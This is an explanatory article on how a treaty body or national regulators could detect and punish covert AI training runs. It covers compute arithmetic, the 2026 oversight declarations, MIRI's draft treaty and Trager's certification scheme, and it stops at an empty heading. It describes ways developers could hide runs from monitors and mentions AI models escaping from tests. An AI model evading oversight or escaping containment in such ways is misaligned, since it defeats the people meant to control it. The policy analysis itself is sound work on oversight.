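# Enforcement against covert AI training and the design of an international oversight body

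## What a covert training run is, and where the rules stand

A covert AI training run is a large computation that a company or state uses to create or improve an AI model and hides from an authority entitled to know about it. Concern about covert runs comes from proposals to limit or supervise the training of the most capable models. Any such limit gives somebody a reason to cheat, so its designers have to decide who would look for hidden runs, who would determine whether one had taken place, and what would happen to the people and governments responsible. As of December 2026, no treaty in force caps AI training or requires anyone to declare it. Most of the enforcement tools under discussion are therefore proposals, or precedents from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control.

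### Training, chips and FLOP

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces for any input. A training run is the computation that sets or changes these weights. The weights start out random. Computers give the model a stretch of text without the next word, compare the model's prediction with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across trillions of words. Developers then have the model attempt tasks, and the computers reinforce whatever worked. This also counts as training because it changes the weights.

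A training run produces a file. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than was needed to train it. Inspectors can therefore look for a building full of machines during the run, but a month later they may be looking for a drive.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Two of the six compute the model's guess, and four work out the corrections. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 10²⁶. A training threshold is an amount of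 FLOP above which a developer must declare a run, submit it to monitoring or stop it. Regulators care about what the finished model can do, and FLOP is only a proxy for that. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

Analysts usually measure hardware against the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. They convert mixed collections of chips into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two. No chip reaches its top speed in training, because it spends part of its time waiting for data, and 40% of top speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a thousand would take eight years. Finishing in three months would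 require roughly 32,000.

Those chips also have to work as one machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the 500-billion-parameter model, along with the other values that training has to track, takes up about 8 terabytes, enough to fill a hundred chips. The chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, so developers prefer to put them in one site, or a few, with very fast connections. Thirty-two thousand H100s draw more than 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. A handful of firms design such chips, one Taiwanese company (TSMC) manufactures most of them, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Most proposals for controlling AI training begin with chips because chips in these numbers are hard to get and fairly hard to hide, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

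### Three situations, and who can be punished

A training run is covert if someone was required to declare it to an authority and did not. Secrecy alone is not enough, since companies routinely hide ordinary runs from their competitors. The possible responses depend heavily on who had to declare what, and to which authority.

A company might hide a training run from its own government by splitting the work among several rented data centres and reporting each piece as a separate, smaller job. This can already happen, since a few jurisdictions have reporting duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act. The government has police, courts and the power to demand records, and the company's employees live under its laws.

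A state that hides a training run from its treaty partners is a harder problem, because the violator controls the police and the courts. Suppose a state agrees to a cap on training and then exceeds it at a military site. Its partners can inspect the site only if the treaty gives them the right and the state lets them in. Any action they take afterwards is between governments. This case is hypothetical because no such treaty is in force, but similar cases have occurred in arms control.

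A company may also train a model that an agreement forbids in a country that never joined, perhaps after moving its chips there for the purpose. "Covert" describes this case poorly, because the host country had no duty to declare the run and broke no promise. The agreement's members may feel just as threatened. They can refuse to sell chips to the country or trade with it, but they cannot claim a treaty violation, and they would have to justify any further action under general international law. One situation can also turn into another. For example, a government that discovers a domestic company's hidden run and quietly protects it has begun to deceive its treaty partners.

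Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to an agreement, using tools such as satellites, inspectors and chip registers. Enforcement is what others do to stop, punish or deter a violation, from a fine to an air strike. Better verification does not by itself solve the problem of enforcement. A rational would-be violator compares the gain from cheating with the expected penalty, which is roughly the chance of detection, times the chance that a penalty follows detection, times the size of the penalty. If detection is 90% likely but a penalty follows only one time in ten, the violator faces a 9% chance of being penalized. Perfect detection would raise that to just 10%, while doubling the chance that a penalty follows detection would raise it to 18%.

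Between the two, someone has to judge whether satellite images, power bills and an informant's story show that a violation took place. A non-compliance finding is a treaty body's formal decision that a state has committed a violation.

Penalties also differ by target. A state can lose the benefits of a treaty, or face sanctions or countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a wronged state may take to make a violator comply. A company can lose money, its licence or its chips. An individual can go to prison. Some critics of treaty-making would rely almost entirely on penalties for companies and the people who run them. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued in September that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies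 carried on. Spielkamp thought existing European law and laws against hacking would be enough if authorities enforced them and executives faced prison or their firms faced fines in the billions. That is plausible for a company with offices and customers in Europe or the United States, but it would help much less against a project that a government is running or shielding, since that government would have to bring the prosecution.

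### The position in December 2026

At the close of the UN General Assembly's debate in September, its president said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The most prominent request for an international body came on 21 September, when the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a declaration. They want companies to accept mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before deploying a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

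Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at launch. The official text carries 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen's for the Commission and those of Finland's president and prime minister. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same count, while some reports give 22 countries because they treat every name as a country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries a day later. This may reflect a late arrival, since the list was open to new endorsements, or Finland's second signature. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as not having signed, though the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he hoped to broker a global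 agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

Both initiators have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organisation that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Støre drew the comparison, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar agency within the UN, but that the question should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it belongs to the UN, according to the Greek outlet enikos.gr's *AI*. The declaration falls far short of creating such an agency. It is non-binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and it contains no penalties. It also ties its testing demand to deployment, so the demand would not cover a developer who trains a model in secret and uses it only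 in-house.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They were worried about models escaping from tests, which had happened several times that year. A registry of incidents would not by itself reveal an undeclared training run. An earlier campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, which is now less than a month away, but they have not done so.

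On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados that the UN co-hosted, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a new deadline by asking governments to draw up a framework for managing AI risk within a year. The framework would include all countries and be backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By the close of the summit he had softened the request a little, calling on states to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. As a starting point he suggested shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The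 General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December, where delegations will exchange views but adopt no resolutions.

Agreement there will be hard to reach. In November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to pass a Russian resolution against the monopolisation of AI despite Western opposition, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The United States had told the Security Council in September that it rejects global governance of AI development, although American and Chinese officials have promised each other further talks on safety.

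The Paris Call of 9 November, a French initiative, is the closest thing to a joint commitment by governments and AI companies. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and say they will publish non-sensitive findings. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards and oversee compliance. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to giving whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, which could be useful against hidden runs because a run of any size needs staff who know about it.

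Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions training directly in one place, where developers agree to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". They do not agree to tell anyone that a training run is under way, and the text has no training threshold, right of inspection or penalty. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch version. The difference may reflect how delicate the matter is, or it may only be a result of haste.

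The number of signatories has changed too. Canada listed six governments and ten companies on the day of signing. The Dutch list, from a day later, has nine of each, including the governments of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content but told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Macron has suggested strengthening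 enforcement by making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition of access to markets, but the text does not commit any signatory to that.

### Where the views part

People who agree that a hidden run could be dangerous still disagree widely about how to respond. One factual dispute is whether outsiders would usually notice tens of thousands of chips at work within the few months a run takes, while there is still a chance to stop it. If they usually learned of it only afterwards, the weights would already exist, and the only options left would be punishment and damage control. Even if outsiders notice in time, it is uncertain whether governments would penalise a powerful state, or a company their own economy depends on, and whether the penalty would change anyone's behaviour.

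Who should be the judge is also contested. It could be an international secretariat, a vote of member states, a national court, or each rival government acting on its own intelligence, and each of these could fail in an obvious way. Somebody also has to decide what happens to the research. If the weights are deleted, the people who devised the method still know it. If they are kept, the enforcer gains the capability that the rule was meant to deny to everyone. Classifying the work hides it from imitators, but also from the scientists who could have found out whether it was dangerous.

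## The case for a treaty body with inspectors and escalating penalties

Supporters of a treaty body argue that it could reduce mutual suspicion between governments. Two governments might both prefer that nobody trained a more dangerous model, yet both keep training because each expects the other to cheat. Inspectors could give each government reason to believe the other is complying. If one did cheat, an agreed series of penalties could give its rivals alternatives to ignoring the violation or bombing the data centre.

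The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

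They think superintelligence built with today's methods could well kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10% chance of this, roughly where many experts put it, is far too high. On that premise, punishing a violator afterwards achieves nothing, and one hidden project anywhere can defeat the effort. The agreement therefore has to reach every country, including those that never sign. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

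Readers who think the danger is much smaller may still like parts of the design, and according to the paper, a halt would also reduce misuse and job losses. But the harsher penalties are hard to defend without assuming the greater danger.

In its *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft, MIRI argues that governments that come to see superintelligence as a threat to their survival may attack a rival's project whether or not an agreement exists. An agreement would give them ways to check their suspicions first, and milder measures to try before force.

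### Limits on training and chips

Each member state would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, because copies of many are public and no government could recall them, but they could not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to any one model. The technical body that runs the system could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for things like safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

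These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. The MIRI team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and accepts that its own figure is a gamble. The team also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, by which time a 10²⁴ FLOP model would be considerably more capable.

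Before a monitored run, the developer would give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP required. The run would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site. The code could use only techniques on an approved list, which would keep out methods discovered in breach of the research rules. Monitors could ask for copies of the model during the run and pause it if the model's abilities worried them.

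This would cover quite small projects. MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars, so a run at the bottom of the monitored range would cost about ten thousand dollars. A university department in any member state would need signatures from both superpowers to run an experiment of that size.

Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site under continuous monitoring. Chips in separate places would count together if they had fast connections between them or worked on the same job. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, remotely if necessary, as cloud customers already do. States would register every such cluster within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. If inspectors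 could not reliably tell what the chips at a site were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

One objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is needlessly low, since a cluster of that size would need many centuries to match the largest training runs of 2025. According to the proposal, the limit was chosen to fit its own training ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about two years. A lower limit had been considered, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from that August, described a limit of eight.

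Finding clusters this small is a more serious problem. The authors think inspectors could find 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". An appendix to the draft allows two years to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. For clusters this size, the rule would rely mostly on owners' honesty, with some help from sales records and informants.

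The training limits also assume that no existing model is dangerous merely to run. The paper proposing them called this probably true as of August 2025, but warned that if it stopped being true, inspectors would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be much more invasive. The assumption looks weaker now. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its capacity for cyberattacks, according to a mid-2026 article in Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI. An agreement signed today would probably need rules on running the strongest existing models, which the draft largely leaves out.

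### Restrictions on research

A cap on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. The paper uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the banned level, would by then take only 10²², the level at which monitoring starts. Some advances also arrive all at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate the paper cites, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. Eventually home computers would be enough, and in the paper's view, nobody should monitor those and probably nobody could.

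Article VIII therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across many small sites or otherwise staying below the thresholds, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

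A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Scientists could continue controlled research if they let the division monitor it. Nobody could do prohibited research, and states would have to stop people within their jurisdiction from funding, teaching or publishing it.

Under Article IX, each state gives the job of enforcement to a national agency. The agency would stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them which research is restricted, and take reports from anyone who accidentally produced a forbidden result. It would also punish offenders. Penalties have to be proportionate to the offence and heavy enough to deter, and legislatures would have to pass any laws needed. The draft sets no scale of fines or prison terms. It cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act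 of 1946, under which people could go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. A footnote suggests that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In a separate post, MIRI argues that researchers should know they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement.

American and Chinese officials could check that states were doing this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in organisations whose work resembled the forbidden kind. The small number of people involved makes this more feasible. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and the people essential to frontier work in the hundreds. Paying researchers to do other work could also help. After the Soviet collapse, the International Science and Technology Center kept weapons scientists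 in peaceful jobs, and MIRI wants the coalition to fund safer work for former AI developers.

Many scientists would object on principle to any restriction on research. The authors agree that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea" and defend this one only as a necessity. They hope the ban could be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI.

Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. According to the published draft, a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Such research is easier to hide than a frontier training run because it needs only a few discreet colleagues, not a large building. Since the training limits lose their value without the research ban, verifying the ban is probably the most fragile part of the design.

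### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council governs the treaty body, and its first members are the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, and approves inspections. Both members must agree to all of these decisions, and either can veto the technical body's actions. Other powerful states might join later. The authors argue that the arrangement reflects where power over AI already lies, and they think a small Council could adapt the rules more quickly.

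The Coalition Technical Body would do the day-to-day work. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Its divisions would track chips, check how owners use them, control research, gather reports of violations and test new models. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could immediately change a FLOP threshold, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

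The technical body would depend on members' intelligence services, since it would have no spy satellites of its own. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and the body would pass everything it learned to both countries, unfiltered.

Members outside the Council have much less say. They can send someone to the research division, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council does not have to adopt their suggestions, and an amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree on it.

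Small states might reasonably ask why they should join. MIRI acknowledges that monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies, and that they have less intelligence capacity. It answers that the founding powers would do most of the early work, and that richer members would share costs and provide technical help. Under the draft, the Council's members pay the regular budget. Countries that joined would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications. Countries that stayed out would lose their supply of chips and could have their AI services banned from members' markets. These terms address the complaint about money fairly well, but they do little for a government that objects to inspections under rules that Washington and Beijing can rewrite between themselves.

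The plan also depends on two governments that did not join even this autumn's non-binding declarations. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. They imagine the two countries first jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then giving advance notice of major training runs, and only then negotiating binding limits.

### From suspicion to penalty

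Suppose a former aluminium smelter in a member state is drawing a suspicious amount of power, and an informant reports several thousand undeclared chips inside. Another member that learns of this notifies the government concerned, the Director-General and the Council at the same time. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these steps, allows ten days for an explanation. The proposal sets a shorter deadline because AI moves faster. By the proposal's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

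If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Both Council members have to agree, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Once they agree, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, in case someone is removing the model. The accuser and the accused both approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the agreement. No member has to accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the Council raises the limit.

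If the accused government uses all its allotted time, the inspectors will arrive about six days after the first notice, plus however long the Council takes to decide. The draft sets no deadline for that decision. Article X also gives members a faster option, which is to skip the correspondence and request an inspection directly.

If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring or further restrictions, require the state to surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures that go as far as military force. These responses range from mild to severe, but the Council does not have to start with the mildest. Surrender of hardware suits covert training particularly well, since a state that only pays a fine still has the means to try again.

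### The use of force

Protective Actions may include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its hardware. A member state can take them on its own, without waiting for the Council to find a violation. Article XII requires only "credible evidence" that a state or other group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target does not have to be a member. The proposal relies on the right of self-defence, although it is disputed whether that right covers force this far ahead of an attack.

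Article II further lowers the threshold for a strike by having members presume that any unauthorised development above the training limits is an attempt at superintelligence. The accuser therefore does not have to prove intent, which an outside government could seldom do. But a modest commercial project, such as an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP costing perhaps two million dollars, could also, on paper, meet the first condition for a strike.

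Other conditions limit this power. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, though only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the operation to annex territory, take resources or change a regime. At the outset, or as soon as security allows, it must publish the operation's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips. The other members promise not to retaliate.

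The Council reviews each action afterwards, and a state that went too far can face the same penalties as any other violator. This check is weak, partly because it comes after the damage and partly because the two states best equipped to carry out a strike are also the reviewers. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it would not cover a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave such threats unspoken, but they spell theirs out because they think a clear threat deters better and a written rule can define when force is unacceptable. They also hope that the dispute procedure is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling. The best argument for including the article is that powerful states can already sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the draft would at least require them to explain themselves and say when they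 would stop.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under that convention. During that year, it must either transfer every chip cluster above the limit and its advanced chip-making equipment to Council-approved control, or permanently disable them under supervision. If it starts dangerous work after leaving, it faces Protective Actions like any other non-member.

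A government that leaves in order to build a forbidden system has no reason to ship its chips abroad first. The paper acknowledges this and cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme under sanctions. It mentions some stronger safeguards but leaves them out of the draft. For instance, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.

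The most drastic safeguard would be to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one with working data centres could move quickly and leave others little time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would take away useful AI services, and because they are optimistic that monitoring would be enough if backed by real willingness to enforce the rules.

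### How other drafts would enforce a ban

The November draft had a predecessor on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. That model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same FLOP thresholds and chip limit as the November draft, and its terms on force, in Article XII, are nearly identical. Its institutions are quite different, though. Under Article III, an International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a conference in which every member had one vote.

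| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Vote for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Approval of a monitored run | Thirty days' silence counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing, on site |
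| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Review of Protective Actions | By the Council, which reports to all members | By the Council |
| Regular budget | All members pay, on a scale based on UN contributions | Council members pay |

The earlier version is fairer to smaller countries, and no single state could stop an inspection. The two powers that matter most would have to concede more under it, however, because a majority of other governments could send inspectors to their most sensitive sites. The November draft gives up that independence, presumably to make both powers more likely to sign.

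Other proposals are vaguer about what happens to violators. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. The treaty would commit governments to emergency response plans and whistleblower protections, but it leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, gives a large role to national regulators, who could shut down training runs or whole projects and revoke licences permanently. The regulators would need real independence from politicians, which would be difficult to secure in China.

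In Persuasion, Miotti suggested that members of a prohibition agreement could respond to an outsider's project with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The article does not mention military force. Governments would find an agreement limited to these measures much easier to sign, but they would have no agreed next step if sanctions failed. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a next step, but many governments would find that part of the draft the hardest to accept.

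### Power over citizens

Even if the agreement worked well between states, it would give governments more power at home. They would register every sizeable cluster, monitor permitted training and track scientists' careers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They mainly reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of the same kind. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

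They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers, joint international control and openness could limit abuse. Their November draft is also slightly milder than its predecessor in *If Anyone Builds It*. Article IX of the earlier version would have had officials track researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, while the November draft mentions only employment.

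The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but anyone who doubts it is coming will see a definite increase in state power justified by a speculative danger. The safeguards are also weakest in the countries that need them most, because each government would run its own enforcement agency and could use a vague charge of restricted research against a critic. The draft protects people who report violations by forbidding members to retaliate against them and voiding gagging clauses in their contracts. It also requires other states to offer them asylum and help them travel safely, though an informant inside a secret state project would still have to get out of the country first.

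## The case for certifying countries and punishing companies under national law

A treaty like MIRI's would work only if the United States and China let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty between them for now. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, he proposes an international body that governments could set up within months. It would judge governments and leave companies to national regulators. Countries that failed to regulate their AI developers properly would lose access to other members' AI technology.

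A company that hides a training run nearly always does so in a country whose government could already investigate and punish it. On this view, the international body's job is to make sure every government uses those powers.

### From agreed standards to lost trade

Trager, Harack and ten others worked out the design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The paper describes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and other territories with their own laws.

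Member governments would start by agreeing on minimum standards. The 2023 version suggests licensing models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before creating a large model, a developer would describe it to its national regulator, including the training procedure, data and hardware. Data-centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report any customer who was training a frontier model. The reporting duty matters most for covert runs on rented machines, because a regulator with reports from every operator could notice a developer splitting one run among several operators.

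Trager's new essay adds standards that reflect concerns current in 2026. Members could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require that AI systems develop their successors only under close supervision and with a way to stop the process.

Each government would then write the standards into its own law and choose its own penalties. The organisation would review whether the law met the standard and whether the regulator could enforce it. Trager thinks checking the law is easy, since laws are public. For example, the organisation could find out whether American companies have to report AI incidents without sending an inspector to California. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, though its own authorities would still have to impose any penalty.

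A country that failed the review would lose trade. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and would refuse to export chips, cloud computing or advanced models to that country. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold the materials for making chips. Countries that passed would get easier access to all of these.

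Sanctions often fail because each government wants others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so it would take a collective decision to stop enforcing the rules. They admit that if one or two of the largest markets left, the others would have less to lose by following, and the arrangement might unravel.

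One reason to keep international staff out of companies is secrecy. Anyone who examined a frontier developer closely enough to judge its safety would probably learn how it trains its models, and could pass that on. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to gain nuclear know-how. Under their scheme, countries such as the United States and China would each examine their own companies.

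The drawback is that the organisation would know only what governments chose to tell it. Trager now proposes to fill some of this gap with data from the companies that rent out computing power, which would check the work running on their machines for violations. Every member would impose the same duty, so no provider would lose customers by being strict. Members could later add a global register of computing capacity.

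### How audits work in aviation and shipping

Both papers borrow from industries in which governments already check one another. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines. Its auditors assess whether the state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system of licences. If they find a serious gap, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground an aircraft. It often helps states improve their supervision instead. Trager and colleagues recount that after an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

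The sanctions come from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators separately from ICAO. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, including those with good safety records, so all of them had a reason to press their government for better supervision.

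In shipping, the International Maritime Organization has audited its member states since 2016. Port officials handle day-to-day enforcement by boarding foreign ships, checking their certificates and equipment, and detaining unsafe ones. A shipowner can register a vessel in a lax country, but officials can still inspect it when it docks elsewhere.

The weak point of both comparisons is that a ship or an aircraft has to arrive physically at a place where somebody can inspect it, whereas a company can train a model in an uncertified country and sell answers over the internet, or use the model only in-house. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border and that export rules would have to adapt. Chips are much more like ships, so the scheme's export rules look stronger than its import rules.

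### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

Trager's favourite precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Its staff is still small; Lawfare described it as a 65-person body based in Paris.

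*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains how a country ends up on one of FATF's lists. FATF's secretariat sets a timetable at least six months before a visit and appoints a team of about five, including specialists in law, finance and policing. The country sends its laws and evidence that they work. The team spends about ten working days in the country and drafts a report. FATF's members, who decide the final text, discuss the report in a plenary meeting no sooner than 27 weeks after the visit.

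If a country has serious weaknesses but agrees to fix them, FATF puts it on the "grey list" and monitors it more closely. If a country does not cooperate, FATF puts it on the "blacklist" and asks other governments to make their banks apply extra checks or stronger measures. In February 2021, only Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist, while 19 countries were on the grey list (Kida and Paetzold, 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

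FATF's grey-listing of a country doesn't formally restrict transactions, but banks respond to it. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face a fine in the billions or lose the partner banks it uses to handle dollars, so leaving a listed country may be cheaper than checking every client there. Many banks also feed the list into automated compliance systems, which tighten their checks when FATF publishes a change. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this general process market enforcement, because banks and investors do the punishing.

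### What being listed does to a country

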